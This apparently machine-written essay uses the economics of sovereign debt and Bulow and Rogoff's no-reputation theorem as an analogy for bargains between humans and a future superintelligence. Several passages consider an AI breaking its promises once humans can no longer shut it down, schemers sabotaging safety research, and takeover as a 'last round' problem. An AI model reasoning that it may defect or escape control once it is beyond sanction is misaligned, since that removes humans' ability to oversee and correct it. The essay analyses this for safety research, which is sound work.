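# Sovereign debt without enforcement as an analogy for bargains between humans and a superintelligence

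## What do a defaulting government and a superintelligence that breaks a promise have in common?

Sovereign debt is money that a government owes to banks, to investors who bought its bonds, and to other governments or international lenders such as the International Monetary Fund. The debts are contracts, much like a company's, and most governments honour them most of the time, even though creditors have little power to enforce them. Farah-Yacoub, Graf von Luckner and Grund, in *The International Financial Architecture and Sovereign Debt Crisis Resolution*, attribute this weak enforcement to states' immunity in one another's courts and the lack of a central court to hear disputes.

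If a company stops paying its debts, its creditors can sue, and a court can make it hand over assets, restructure its debts or, in the end, close down and sell what remains. Panizza, Sturzenegger and Zettelmeyer (2009), in *The Economics and Law of Sovereign Debt and Default*, explain why these remedies work so poorly against a state. Few of a government's assets lie abroad, and the law shields many of those. A government also can't credibly promise to surrender its assets at home, because after a default the same government would have to hand them over. So collateral, meaning property that a lender may take if the borrower fails to pay, gives foreign lenders little protection. Bulow and Rogoff (1988), in *Sovereign Debt*, judged the assets that creditors could take from a defaulting state to be "generally negligible".

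Sovereign immunity is weaker than it used to be. Until after the Second World War, creditors generally could not sue a foreign state without its consent. The United States in 1976 and Britain in 1978 passed laws that removed immunity for commercial activity, and in 1992 the US Supreme Court ruled that issuing bonds abroad counts as commercial. Creditors can now win a judgment fairly easily, but collecting on it is still hard. *Sovereign defaults in court* (Schumacher, Trebesch and Enderlein, 2018) draws on more than 10,000 pages of court records and identifies 158 disputes between foreign commercial creditors and 34 defaulting governments from 1976 to 2010, nearly all of them in American or British courts. Eighty-five ended in a settlement out of court, and in only ten did the government pay a judgment. Creditors have tried to seize presidential aircraft, an Argentine navy ship and some Argentine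 dinosaur fossils on show in Europe, but courts rejected most such attempts. Litigation can still hurt a government, as when a few creditors holding less than $500 million of the Republic of Congo's debt blocked the country's oil exports for years.

A borrower defaults when it fails to pay what it promised. A government rarely defaults because it has run out of money, as people usually imagine a household or small firm does. It can raise taxes, cut wages or import less, so whether it pays depends mainly on how much hardship it will impose at home in order to pay people abroad. Until mid-2017, Venezuela's government paid its bondholders in full and on time, even though the country lacked basic food and medicine and the government was defaulting on most of its other creditors. According to press reports that Schumacher and colleagues cite, it feared that bondholders would seize oil shipments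 and other assets abroad. A government with the same money but under less legal pressure might have stopped paying much earlier. Governments usually become unwilling to pay before they become unable to, so the theory of sovereign debt treats default mainly as a choice by a debtor that could have paid.

On that view, a government repays only if it thinks defaulting would leave it worse off. Gelpern and Panizza's *Enough Potential Repudiation* (2022) surveys four decades of attempts to identify how default harms a government, and reports that governments of low- and middle-income countries still borrow far more than the theory predicts. In *Why do countries repay their debts?*, a 2015 World Economic Forum article, Bulow and Rogoff themselves said it was unresolved what foreign creditors can do to a state that doesn't pay.

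A government might repay its debts to avoid exclusion or sanctions. Exclusion is the refusal of new loans after a default. This definition doesn't settle whether the defaulter can still put money in a foreign bank or buy insurance, and much of the argument will depend on that. A sanction is any cost that creditors can impose beyond refusing new loans, such as seizing assets, blocking trade or persuading their own governments to intervene. If creditors have no sanctions, they can rely only on what Bulow and Rogoff call a reputation contract, an unenforceable promise that the debtor keeps only to preserve its ability to make such promises again.

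### Weighing a gain today against losses later

A shopkeeper receives stock on credit from a wholesaler every month. If she pays the bill, she makes a profit of 3. If she skips it, she is 10 better off that month, but the wholesaler never delivers again. If this were their only transaction, she would skip the bill. But they expect to keep dealing with each other, so this is a repeated interaction, and skipping the bill costs her 3 in every later month. After four of those months she has lost 12, which is more than the 10 she gained.

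That count treats money in four months as equal to money now, which few people do. A discount factor is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a benefit one period later is worth today. With a factor of 0.9, a payment of 100 next month is worth 90 now. A patient agent has a factor close to 1. If the shopkeeper's factor is δ, a profit of 3 every month, starting next month, is worth 3δ/(1 − δ) to her today. When δ is 0.9, this comes to 27, more than the 10 she could take now, so she pays. When δ is 0.5, it comes to only 3, so she does not. She is indifferent when δ is 10/13, or about 0.77.

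Present value is what a stream of future payments is worth today at a given interest rate. At 5 per cent, 100 due in a year is worth about 95 today, because 95 in the bank would grow to roughly 100. The market sets the interest rate, which need not match the discount factor of the person or system making the choice. Bulow and Rogoff measure a country's reputation debt by the expected present value of its future repayments, not by the sum printed on the contract. If everyone expects the debtor to break the promise, the debt is worth nothing.

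Patience helps the shopkeeper keep her word only because she has something to lose. If she retires or finds another supplier on equally good terms, her loss from not paying falls from 3 a month to 0, and no discount factor below 1 will make her pay.

### A loan to a superintelligence

A superintelligence is an AI system far more capable than humans at nearly every task. One proposal is that humans might strike a bargain with an AI before it becomes superintelligent. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, an essay on If Anyone Builds It, the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book about superintelligence, describes a simple version. A young AI is indifferent to what humans want, but humans can still shut it down. They let it grow, and in exchange it agrees to spend a significant fraction of the universe's resources, once it controls them, on a future that humans would consider wonderful.

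One scenario in the essay shows why someone might offer such a bargain. A laboratory is negotiating with its AI under time pressure because a reckless competitor is two months away from building a superintelligence that would wipe out both humanity and the laboratory's AI. The laboratory and its AI would each gain from a deal they both kept.

A bargain with a superintelligence follows the same order as a loan. Humans first give the AI freedom to act, perhaps computing power or money, and, most importantly, refrain from turning it off while they still can. The AI owes them something later, which might be a share of resources, safety or simply non-interference. By the time it is due, nobody can compel the AI to provide it.

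Most current proposals for deals with AI systems reverse this order, so that the AI performs first and humans pay later. In Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers*, a "schemer" is an AI that strategically works against its developers. It reveals its misalignment or stops sabotaging safety research, and humans pay it later, for instance through a foundation that holds a donation earmarked for its interests. Humans are the main debtors in these deals, and the central difficulty is whether the AI can trust them. But humans can also be lenders in deals with such AIs. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* sorts the things humans might buy by how soon they can check delivery. They can check some evidence of misalignment on the spot, so buying it is close to a cash purchase. They can probably confirm only afterwards that an AI has kept a promise not to take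 over, so paying for that promise in advance is a form of lending.

The parts of the loan to a superintelligence line up with those of sovereign debt roughly as follows.

| Part | Government borrowing abroad | Bargain with a future superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Debtor | A government | The AI system, and the superintelligence it becomes |
| Creditor | Foreign banks, bondholders, other governments | Humans: a developer, a state or humanity at large |
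| Loan | Money now | Freedom to act, resources, restraint while shutdown is still possible |
| Repayment | Interest and principal | A share of resources, safety, non-interference |
| Exclusion | No new loans | No further bargains that rest on trust |
| Saving | Foreign assets, reserves, prepaid insurance | The system's own stock of energy, hardware and other resources |
| Sanction | Seizing assets, blocking trade | Shutdown, limits on electricity or computing power |

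The last row changes over time. While humans are strong enough, they can impose sanctions, and a misaligned system may behave well simply because stealing would leave it worse off. Once the system can evade or undo anything humans try, they have no sanctions left to list in that row. From here on, "superintelligence" means one that humans cannot punish, unless otherwise noted.

Both cases also assume a debtor without honour. Economists model a government that keeps its word only when doing so is in its interest, and the If Anyone Builds It essay argues that AI systems are unlikely to value promise-keeping for its own sake. On this account, human honour is a shortcut that evolution produced, and training an AI would probably not produce the same one. That argument is open to doubt. An AI that did care about its promises would make the rest of the analysis largely unnecessary, just as an honest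 government would make most of the sovereign-debt literature unnecessary.

A further obstacle in the same essay is that even an AI able to bind its future self could not prove to humans that it had done so, and humans who cannot tell AIs that keep deals from AIs that break them will treat both alike. This problem is serious but separate from the one that sovereign debt illustrates. Investors can know a finance ministry's motives quite well and still expect default, because they can see that repayment would be a bad deal for the country. Likewise, even if humans understood a superintelligence's goals perfectly, they could still ask whether those goals gave it any reason to keep its promise.

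A superintelligence might break a promise because it lacks a continuing gain from keeping it, like the 3 a month in the shopkeeper example. Impatience is probably not the reason. Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, argues that such a system would be quite patient, since it has no natural lifespan and can be restored from a backup. The essay compares the moment when a system outgrows human control to the last round of a repeated game, and offers as a precedent the treaties that European powers broke with Native American peoples once those peoples could no longer resist. Any harm to the Europeans' reputation with other partners was evidently not enough to deter them.

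Thompson has the nearest thing to an economic model of this situation, and it comes out more hopeful. The superintelligence in it gives human welfare no weight and wants zinc, which humans produce. In one version nobody can punish it or flee from it. It can take everything at once, gaining S now and a meagre s in every later period because humans lose the incentive to produce, or it can take a moderate T in every period. It chooses moderation if

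δ(S − s) ≥ S − T.

With invented values of 10 for S, 4 for T and 1 for s, any discount factor of two thirds or more is high enough. This is the shopkeeper's problem with future zinc in place of future deliveries. However, the superintelligence holds back because it wants what humans make, not because it has promised to. Another version of the model includes credit, but there the superintelligence pays in advance and humans owe the zinc, which reverses the roles of debtor and creditor. Thompson draws on theories of autocrats and a study of trade with bandits in precolonial Africa, not on the sovereign-debt literature.

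That literature applies most directly to a debtor whose promise is backed only by its reputation. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) describes reputation as a valuable asset that an agent can put up as collateral, and gives trade and debt as human examples. This fits a government with few seizable assets fairly well. But collateral secures a loan only if the borrower would mind losing it. A government that expects to need foreign money again presumably would. A self-sufficient superintelligence, one that can maintain itself and pursue its aims without human labour, goods, permission or trust, may not expect to need credit again, and it is unclear whether it would then still value its reputation.

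The same doubt arises even for ordinary countries, since Bulow and Rogoff proved that a reputation for repayment cannot by itself sustain lending to a state that can still save and buy insurance after a default. No published work appears to apply their theorem to AI by name, so this report has to work out the application from published results on sovereign debt and on AI.

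## How could the wish to borrow again make a government repay?

A country whose harvest fails every few years has a lasting reason to borrow. It can borrow abroad to get through a bad year and repay after a good one, knowing that another bad year will come. Eaton and Gersovitz (1981), in *Poor-Country Borrowing in Private Financial Markets and the Repudiation Issue*, argued that this expectation can be enough to make a government repay, without anyone needing to seize anything. If it refuses, lenders never lend to it again, and the country must get through every later crop failure on its own harvest. Eaton and Gersovitz gave the full mathematics in a companion article the same year, and Auclert and Rognlie (2014), in *Unique Equilibrium in the Eaton-Gersovitz Model of Sovereign Debt*, describe the model as a benchmark for later quantitative work.

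The argument depends on the fact that an extra meal matters more to someone who is hungry. Economists represent this with a utility function u, which converts a year's consumption into a measure of well-being and rises more and more slowly as consumption grows. Two years of middling consumption are therefore better than a year of plenty followed by a year of hunger, and a government will pay something to even out consumption between years.

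Suppose the government's income this year is y and it owes R. It repays if

u(y) − u(y − R) ≤ δ(A − X).

The left side is what the government gains this year by not paying. On the right, δ is again the discount factor, A is the value, as of next year, of all future years if the government can still borrow, and X is their value if it can't. Aguiar and Amador (2013), in *Sovereign Debt: A Review*, give the general version, which economists call the participation constraint. A larger debt raises the left side but not the right, because lenders exclude a government that defaults in the same way however much it owed. So every country has some level of debt beyond which it won't pay, and lenders who understand the country won't lend it more than that.

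### Incomes of 120 and 80

Suppose a country's income alternates between 120 and 80. Lenders provide 20 in each low year at 5 per cent interest and collect 21 in the following high year. If the country keeps repaying, it consumes 100 in low years and 99 in high years. If it defaults and can then neither borrow nor save, it consumes 80 in low years and 120 in high years for ever.

If the country defaults, it stops paying 21 and receiving 20, so it gains 1 in money every two years. It will repay only if steadier consumption is worth more to it than that gain.

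Let utility be the logarithm of consumption, so that a given percentage change matters equally at any level. Defaulting then raises the country's utility by ln(120/99) = 0.192 in each high year and lowers it by ln(100/80) = 0.223 in each low year. Payments fall due in high years, so a government considering default would gain now and lose a year later. It therefore compares 0.192 with 0.223δ, where δ is its discount factor. Each later pair of years repeats this comparison with both sides discounted equally, so the result is the same. The country repays if δ exceeds about 0.862.

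A country with a factor of 0.8 would therefore default on this loan, and lenders who know that will not offer it. They might still offer a smaller one. The first units of a loan help the most in the low year, and repaying them hurts the least in the high year, so they are the easiest to sustain. The amounts for the same country at 5 per cent interest are as follows.

| Discount factor | Amount the country would like in each low year | Most that lenders can safely provide |
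|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 34 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 28 | 13 |
| 0.90 | 22 | 24 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 29 |

Lenders will lend the least to the impatient country, although it wants to borrow the most. Eaton and Gersovitz call the limit on its borrowing a credit ceiling, and connect it with the country limits that banks were then setting. As long as income is predictable and lenders are well informed, lenders keep their loans below the ceiling and no default happens. The only effect of the fear of default is that lenders refuse some loans. *The Pure Theory of Country Risk* (Eaton, Gersovitz and Stiglitz, 1986) describes the simplest version of this approach as "a theory of rationing, not one of lender losses".

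Charging a known defaulter more interest would not substitute for refusing to lend to it. A government that does not intend to repay does not care what the rate is, and a new loan gives it more debt to default on.

### What makes the threat stronger

Uneven income helps a country borrow. If the incomes in the example were 110 and 90, a country with a discount factor of 0.9 could borrow only about 4.5 in each low year, down from 24, because a low year without credit would be less bad. Ordinary banks, by contrast, prefer borrowers with a steady salary. Bulow and Rogoff note in their World Economic Forum article that if creditors rely on sanctions instead, a country with stable income can borrow more easily.

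Greater aversion to risk also strengthens the incentive to repay. If u(c) is −1/c, which implies twice as much aversion as the logarithm, the country repays the original loan at any discount factor above 0.707. With no aversion, even a perfectly patient government would default, because default gains it 21 now and costs it 20 next year. A higher interest rate weakens the incentive. At 10 per cent interest the country owes 22 instead of 21, and the required discount factor rises to about 0.91. Anything that lets the country manage without lenders also weakens the incentive, such as stockpiles of grain or, in an example from Eaton and Gersovitz, irrigation dams.

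A large need for money is not enough to make a country repay. Consider a poor country that borrows to build factories and expects to grow rich. The loans may benefit it enormously, but eventually it will have all the capital it can profitably use, and after that it will only be paying its lenders. It then loses nothing by being unable to borrow, so it stops paying. Lenders foresee this and don't lend. Eaton and colleagues conclude that the threat of being cut off from loans deters default only if there is always some chance of future payments in both directions. A young AI that wants freedom and resources to grow looks more like this country than like one that borrows to get through bad harvests.

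A known final date also undermines lending. In the last year in which the country could owe anything, it has no future borrowing to protect, so it would default, and nobody will make a loan that falls due then. Lenders therefore can't deter default the year before by threatening exclusion, because the country would get no new loan anyway. The same reasoning rules out the loan before that one, and so on back to the first. This holds however distant the date is, as long as it is certain and both sides know it. The argument is the formal version of the last-round problem that the If Anyone Builds It essay raises about an AI outgrowing human control.

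### Would lenders keep their side of the threat?

In the model, a bank that has never lent to the defaulter also has reason to refuse it. Lenders compete until they earn nothing extra on any loan, so they lose nothing by refusing one. And once everyone expects a defaulter to default again, a new lender expects to lose its money. Eaton and colleagues add some practical reasons. The big international banks deal with one another repeatedly and can punish a bank that lends to a defaulter. The existing lenders usually know the country best, so others take their refusal as a warning. Earlier lenders may also hold seniority clauses, which entitle them to be paid before later lenders and which they can enforce against those lenders in court. This last reason depends on courts, which a pure reputation contract was supposed to do without.

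Even if lenders hold firm, exclusion may not hurt much. Swings between 120 and 80 are far larger than most countries experience. Aguiar and Gopinath (2006), in *Defaultable Debt, Interest Rates and the Current Account*, consider output that varies by about 4 per cent around a steady trend. With their assumptions about risk aversion, a standard approximation implies that a country would give up only about 0.16 per cent of its income for perfectly steady consumption. At their interest rate of 1 per cent a quarter, that would cover the interest on a debt of roughly 4 per cent of a year's output. They cite an average foreign debt of 71 per cent of output at the time of default or restructuring. To support more debt, they assume that exclusion also reduces the country's output by 2 per cent. Bulow and Rogoff say that in most applied versions of the model, added costs of this kind determine how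 much a country can borrow, and reputation contributes little.

Whether a government repays also depends a good deal on how long exclusion lasts. The country in the earlier example, with incomes of 120 and 80, a loan of 20 and a discount factor of 0.9, repays if exclusion is permanent. If lenders eventually forgive a defaulter and let it start again with no debt, the country repays only if they would refuse it loans in at least eight low years, which means excluding it for about sixteen years. Aguiar and Gopinath assume an average exclusion of two and a half years, in line with an estimate they cite, though what happens to real defaulters is an empirical question.

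### Defaults that lenders excuse

So far the country has known its income in advance. If it doesn't, a repayment may fall due in a bad year, when 21 is much harder to give up. Lenders can keep the loan so small that the country will pay regardless, or they can accept some defaults and charge for them. Oberhofer (2015), in *Sovereign Default Incentives in Emerging Market Economies*, considers a country that pays only in good years, when good and bad years are equally likely. Lenders then need at least twice the safe repayment in good years, so a loan of 20 would have to bring in 42. Volatility makes exclusion more painful, but it now also makes a bad year on the due date more serious.

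In *Sovereign Debt as a Contingent Claim*, Grossman and Van Huyck (1985) proposed that lenders and governments both understand from the start that the country will pay less if things go badly, even though the written contract names a single sum. They had observed that governments mostly defaulted in identifiably bad times, usually paid part of what they owed, and could often borrow again soon afterwards. This is hard to reconcile with a model in which any missed payment permanently excludes a country from borrowing.

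Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance of a disaster in the year of repayment, and everyone understands that the country will then pay nothing. To receive 21 on average, lenders must collect about 23.3 when there is no disaster. The country pays extra in normal years and gets relief in terrible ones, so the loan also works as insurance. Its advantage over an ordinary policy is that the country receives the money beforehand and doesn't have to get many foreign insurers to pay after the disaster.

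Grossman and Van Huyck call a shortfall that fits this understanding an excusable default. Lenders expected it and have already charged for it, so they go on lending. Repudiation is a refusal to pay without such an excuse, and a government loses its reputation only if it repudiates. In their model, governments sometimes default excusably but never repudiate. A government is most tempted to repudiate in the best years, when it owes the most. The amount it would still pay in those years therefore limits how much insurance it can get for the bad ones.

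This works only if both sides can see whether the disaster really happened. Otherwise a government could plead disaster every year. Aguiar and Amador report that output averaged 1.6 per cent below trend at the start of 169 defaults, which fits the idea that governments default when they have an excuse, but more than a third of those defaults began with income at or above trend. Some of those governments may have had excuses that national income doesn't capture, such as a war or a collapse in tax revenue. Adam and Grill nevertheless develop the insurance idea further, and find that default can remain the best policy even when it has costs of a plausible size.

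To judge whether a debtor still values its reputation, a lender should watch whether it pays when it has plenty of money and no excuse. A missed payment alone isn't enough to tell.

### What the defaulter does with the money

In the example, a country that defaults consumes 120 one year and 80 the next, forever. Most households with that income would save in the good years. Eaton and Gersovitz recognized that a country could do the same, and listed foreign reserves and foreign investments among the other ways to even out consumption. But they thought these would be of little use to a government in default, because creditors might confiscate whatever it held abroad, as banks had recently done with Iranian deposits. The government might have to save in something like gold, which earns no interest.

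The formal models differ in how they treat saving. In Oberhofer's account of the companion article, the version with predictable income lets the country save, at an interest rate that may differ from the one it pays on loans. The version with random income leaves saving out for simplicity. Grossman and Van Huyck also leave it out, arguing that a limited stock of savings could never smooth consumption completely.

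Confiscation is a sanction, though, so a theory that relies on it does not explain repayment by reputation alone. Bulow and Rogoff's objection starts with a defaulter whose savings cannot be confiscated. When the government in the example defaults, it keeps the 21 it was about to send abroad, and the calculation assumes that it consumes all of it by the end of the year.

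## Why does that incentive disappear once the borrower can save?

Suppose the country deposits 19.05 of that 21 in a foreign bank at 5 per cent and consumes the rest. A year later the deposit has grown to 20. The country withdraws it and consumes 100 in the low year, as it did when lenders supplied the 20. It can deposit another 19.05 in the next high year and repeat this for ever.

| | High year | Low year |
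|---|---|---|
| Income | 120 | 80 |
| Consumption if it repays the loan | 99 | 100 |
| Consumption if it defaults and cannot save | 120 | 80 |
| Consumption if it defaults and saves | 100.95 | 100 |

A government that defaults and then saves has as much in low years as before and 1.95 more in every high year. Defaulting therefore brings an immediate gain and no later loss, so even a perfectly patient government defaults.

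A smaller loan doesn't help, because the gain from default shrinks in proportion to the loan and never reaches zero. When saving was impossible, lenders could safely provide some amount to the more patient countries, such as 24 at a discount factor of 0.9. Once countries can save, those amounts all fall to zero. The return on savings doesn't matter much either. If the government could save only in gold, at no interest, it would have to put aside 20 instead of 19.05, but it would still be 1 better off in every high year. To keep this country paying when it can earn 5 per cent on deposits, lenders could ask for no more than 19.05 in return for a loan of 20.

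Lenders who expect this don't lend, and that hurts the country too. If its first year is a low one, it has to live on 80 instead of 100, and it can build up savings only afterwards. The extra 1.95 in each later high year has a present value of 20 in that first year, the same as the loan it didn't get. With logarithmic utility and a discount factor of 0.9, it would have preferred the loan. It would promise to repay, but lenders have no reason to believe it.

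In "Sovereign Debt: Is to Forgive to Forget?" (*American Economic Review*, March 1989), Bulow and Rogoff proved that, under fairly general conditions, lenders cannot rely on a small country's reputation for repayment to get their money back. Their theorem extends the example above, which used a fixed pattern of income and a particular loan, to uncertain income and any loan lenders could design.

### Insurance that the country pays for in advance

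A bank deposit is enough when the country knows which years will be bad. Suppose instead that its income each year is either 120 or 80, with equal probability. Under a reputation contract, the country pays foreign investors 20 in every good year and receives 20 in every bad one, so it always consumes 100. Deposits can't copy this perfectly, because a long run of bad years would use them up.

Bulow and Rogoff therefore let the defaulter buy cash-in-advance contracts, in which the country pays first and can only receive money later, as with ordinary insurance. A policy that pays 40 if next year is bad and nothing if it is good pays out 20 on average. An insurer that wants an average return of 5 per cent will sell it for 19.05.

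In some good year, the government stops paying the investors their 20 and instead buys this policy for 19.05, renewing it every year. It then consumes 120 − 19.05 in good years and 80 + 40 − 19.05 in bad years. Both come to 100.95, so it is better off by 0.95 every year.

In the general definition, the country pays an amount A this year and receives G next year, where G can depend on anything both sides can observe. There are two conditions. The first is that G equals (1 + r)A on average, where r is the world interest rate, so that the seller earns the going return. The second is that G is never negative, so the country never has to pay anything later and the seller doesn't need to trust it. Policies lasting several years would add nothing, since the country can get the same protection by renewing one-year policies.

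A known defaulter could still buy insurance. A new bank would worry about being repaid, but an insurer that has already received its premium would not. Bulow and Rogoff (1989), in *A Constant Recontracting Model of Sovereign Debt*, find it hard to see why anyone would turn this customer away if creditors have no legal rights, except "perhaps the angry banks holding the bad debts". If those banks refused, competing insurers would take the business.

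But the country now has to trust the insurer. Bulow and Rogoff assume that courts in the investors' own countries make investors keep their commitments. Those courts can do little against a foreign government, because sovereign immunity protects states but not banks or insurance companies.

### What the proof assumes

The country is small enough that its borrowing and saving don't move the world interest rate. Many foreign investors compete for its business, and they care only about their average return. Bulow and Rogoff say the argument extends easily to investors who dislike risk. Everyone can observe the country's output, its investment and the shocks that hit it, so a prepaid policy can depend on the same events as an implicit understanding with lenders.

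The country also has no last year, which gives reputation its best chance.

If the country breaks its promise, creditors can't disrupt its trade or seize its deposits, and insurers will still sell it policies. The worst that can happen is that nobody ever accepts an unenforceable promise from it again.

The last assumption is that W, the present value of everything the country will produce from now on, is finite. *Self-Enforcing Debt, Reputation, and the Role of Interest Rates* (Martins-da-Rocha and Vailakis, 2014) explains that if a country's income grows at a steady rate, W is finite only when the interest rate is higher than the growth rate. In the example with alternating incomes, there is no growth and the interest rate is 5 per cent, so W is about 2,110 at the start of a high year.

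### The proof, step by step

Every reputation contract can be written as a list of payments P, one for each date and each possible course of events. P is positive when the country pays its lenders and negative when they give it money. The list may include the excusable defaults that Grossman and Van Huyck described. The country's reputation debt at any date, D, is the expected present value of all the payments from that date on.

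A country can't pay out more than it will ever earn, so D never exceeds W. There must therefore be some share k, between 0 and 1, such that

D ≤ kW

at every date, whatever happens. Take the smallest k for which this is true. If k is 0, the country never owes anything on the strength of its reputation. The proof supposes that k is above 0 and derives a contradiction.

Because k is the smallest share that works, the debt must at some date come very close to its ceiling, kW. Otherwise a smaller share would also have worked. Let y be the country's income in that year. Then at some date

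D > k(W − y),

since the right side lies below the ceiling by ky, which is k times that year's income. (This step needs y to stay above some fixed fraction of W. If output could dwindle towards nothing, or grow without limit after a run of good shocks, the theorem still holds but needs a different proof.)

At that date the country stops paying its lenders. From then on it holds a prepaid portfolio that is worth

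kW − D

at the start of each later year. D is what the country would have owed by then if it had kept to the contract. Since D never exceeds kW, the portfolio's value is never negative, and the country can build it entirely from cash-in-advance contracts.

The portfolio works like a claim on a share k of the country's own income, combined with all the payments of the old reputation contract. It pays the country whatever the lenders would have advanced, and the country puts into it whatever it would have repaid them. The country also receives ky every year. The portfolio is worth nothing when the old debt would have been at its ceiling, which is why the country needs so little money to start it when its debt is near the ceiling.

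To have the right portfolio next year, the country must spend

k(W − y) − (D − P)

this year. This is the value of the share of future income minus the value of the old payments, leaving out this year's income and this year's payment. At the date of default, D is greater than k(W − y), so the expression is smaller than P. The country spends less on the portfolio than it was about to pay its lenders.

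In each later year it receives kW − D from the old portfolio and spends k(W − y) − (D − P) on the new one. Subtracting the first from the second leaves a net payment of

P − ky.

That is less than P whenever k is above 0. So from the date of default onwards, the country pays less than it promised, at every date and in every possible future. The country would therefore break the contract, and lenders who knew this would never agree to it. So k must be 0, and D can never be positive.

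In the example with alternating incomes, k is about 1 per cent. The portfolio then works out as follows.

| | High year | Low year |
|---|---|---|
| Value of present and future income, W | 2,110 | 2,090 |
| Payment under the old contract, P | 21 | −20 |
| Debt under the old contract, D | 21 | 0 |
| Value of the portfolio at the start of the year | 0 | 20.80 |
| Spending on next year's portfolio | 19.81 | 0 |
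| Consumption | 100.19 | 100.80 |

The simple deposit put the whole gain from default into the high years, while this portfolio spreads the same gain across high and low years in proportion to income. With either one, the country is at least as well off in every year as it would be if it repaid.

The proof assumes only that the country prefers more to less, so it doesn't need a utility function. The country's patience, its aversion to risk and the unevenness of its income no longer matter, because after defaulting it can live without loans and give up nothing. Lenders don't need to know anything about what the country wants except that it would always like more. The argument could therefore apply to a debtor whose aims are nothing like a government's.

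The proof also doesn't depend on how lenders would behave after a default, except that they would refuse to accept new promises, whether for a few years or for ever. Even permanent refusal, the harshest penalty available in a pure reputation contract, isn't enough to make a borrower who can save repay.

### Could lenders always offer a larger loan?

Lenders might try to keep a government repaying by always offering a bigger loan later. A country that expects to borrow 30 next year may not want to default on 21 today. *Sovereign debt and incentives to default with uninsurable risks* (Bloise, Polemarchakis and Vailakis, 2017) gives a second proof that helps to show whether this can work. Its simplest form assumes that everyone knows the future.

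For each date, the argument uses the smallest reserve that, if invested then, would cover the country's debt at any single later date. If the country had this reserve, it could follow its old consumption plan without ever being in debt. Carrying the reserve forward costs nothing extra because it earns interest. Once the date of the largest debt, measured in present value, has passed, the country needs a smaller reserve and can consume the difference.

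In the example, the country owes 21 in the first high year, so it needs a reserve of 21 to offset that debt. In the following low year it needs only 20, because 20 will grow to the 21 due a year later. To have 20 in the low year, it must set aside 19.05 now. That leaves 1.95 of the original 21, which is the amount the defaulter consumed in the table at the start. Defaulting gives the country the whole reserve at once, because it no longer pays the 21 it owes.

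To prevent this, the lenders must ensure that the country's debt never reaches a final peak, so the debt has to keep reaching new peaks that grow as fast as interest accumulates. At 5% interest, a country that first borrowed 20 would owe 21 after a year, borrow 21 to repay it, owe 22.05 the year after, and so on, never paying anything out of its own income. After about 96 years it would owe more than 2,110, which is more than all its future income is worth.

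Such a chain of loans is a Ponzi scheme, in which new loans repay old ones. The assumption that W is finite rules it out. With steady growth at or above the interest rate, W would be infinite, and economists have since found exceptions to the theorem in such cases. When W is finite and a contract has the country eventually begin to pay down its debt, there is a date after which the country would do better on its own.

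Bloise and colleagues also found cases in which the defaulter can't reproduce its old consumption, because it can't insure against some risks without going into debt. Bulow and Rogoff's original theorem assumes that the country can insure against every relevant shock.

### Debt that rests on sanctions

Governments do borrow abroad, so something must make them repay. Bulow and Rogoff prove a second theorem for creditors who can do more than refuse new loans. If creditors can reduce the country's output in every year that it remains in default, for example by interfering with its trade, its debt can never exceed the expected present value of those losses.

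Suppose creditors can impose a loss of 1 a year on the country in the example. At 5 per cent interest, a loss of 1 this year and every later year has a present value of 21, exactly what the country owes in a high year. If it defaults and saves, it gains 1.95 in each high year. But the sanction costs it 1 in that year and another 1 in the following low year, which is worth 0.95 in the high year, so the gain and the loss cancel. If creditors could impose a loss of only 0.5 a year, they could collect at most 10.5 and so would lend at most 10.

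The proof is the same as the first, except that it sets aside the part of the debt that the sanctions can support. Let Π be the present value of the sanctions. If D were greater than Π, the excess would be reputation debt, and the country could default and replace it with a prepaid portfolio as before. The portfolio and the sanctions together would cost the country less than the payments it had promised, so the excess must be zero. According to Martins-da-Rocha and Vailakis, a country that would lose a fixed fraction of its output after default can borrow up to that fraction of W, although they argue that exclusion can account for part of this debt once interest rates adjust to borrowing.

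In Bulow and Rogoff's model, a reputation for repayment doesn't let a country borrow more than sanctions alone would support. If sanctions would cost a country 21, it can borrow against that amount even if it has defaulted before, as long as creditors can still impose them. The limit may be lower than 21, because the government can bargain with its creditors over how much it pays to avoid sanctions.

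The second theorem also changes how to interpret the trouble defaulters often have saving or borrowing abroad. Bulow and Rogoff accept that this happens, but attribute it to creditors' legal right to seize what a defaulter holds there. They concede that reputation contracts could support loans if nobody would let a defaulter hold assets abroad. But defaulters would then face a penalty beyond the refusal of new loans, and the theory of pure reputation assumes that this refusal is the only penalty.

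They also point to where lenders prefer to settle disputes. If only reputation mattered, a lender should be as happy to use the debtor's own courts as those of a major creditor country, but if legal pressure matters, it should prefer the creditor country's courts. Nearly all the disputes that Schumacher and colleagues collected went to American or British courts, which fits the view that legal pressure matters.

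The question in the title of the 1989 article is about debt relief. Some people had argued that forgiving part of a poor country's debt would harm the country, because it would lose its reputation for repayment. Bulow and Rogoff replied that this reputation had never helped the country to borrow. A country therefore simply gains if it can persuade its lenders to forgive some of its debt.

### Limits that Bulow and Rogoff acknowledged

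The theorem concerns a reputation for repaying foreign loans, but a default might damage a country's standing more widely. Bulow and Rogoff imagine governments that keep their tariffs low only because each expects the others to do the same. If those governments treated a default like a broken tariff agreement, it could set off a trade war. Bulow and Rogoff accept that this threat could support some lending. But their second theorem then applies, with the harm from the trade war as the sanction, so a trade war that did little harm would support only a small debt. They don't deny that reputation matters in international relations, and their theorem doesn't settle whether breaking a promise to one partner does much harm to relations with others.

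The result also depends on competition among investors. If the country's current lender offers something nobody else can, the country may keep paying to keep that lender. For example, a bank that has spent decades learning how the country's economy works might arrange insurance more cheaply than a newcomer. But the country will pay no more for that advantage than it would cost to switch to someone else. If switching would cost the country in the example 0.1 a year, the advantage would support a debt of about 2.1. Bulow and Rogoff doubted that the cost of changing financial institutions could be large compared with what most poor countries owed. Their reasoning would not rule out a large debt to an irreplaceable creditor.

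A shock may also be visible to everyone but hard to prove in court. Lenders might see that a harvest has failed and informally accept a smaller payment, as in Grossman and Van Huyck's model, while an insurer couldn't write a policy that a court would enforce. A country that defaulted would then be unable to buy the insurance its lenders used to provide. Bulow and Rogoff thought this could explain only small debts. They found it hard to imagine a shock that a huge pool of competing lenders could observe but that no contract could mention. Much of a small country's risk also moves with things that investors already trade. A copper exporter can protect itself against a fall in the price of copper without anyone measuring its national income, and even bad weather often affects several countries at once. If the country needs loans only to cover predictable seasonal swings, it doesn't need to prove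 a shock to an insurer.

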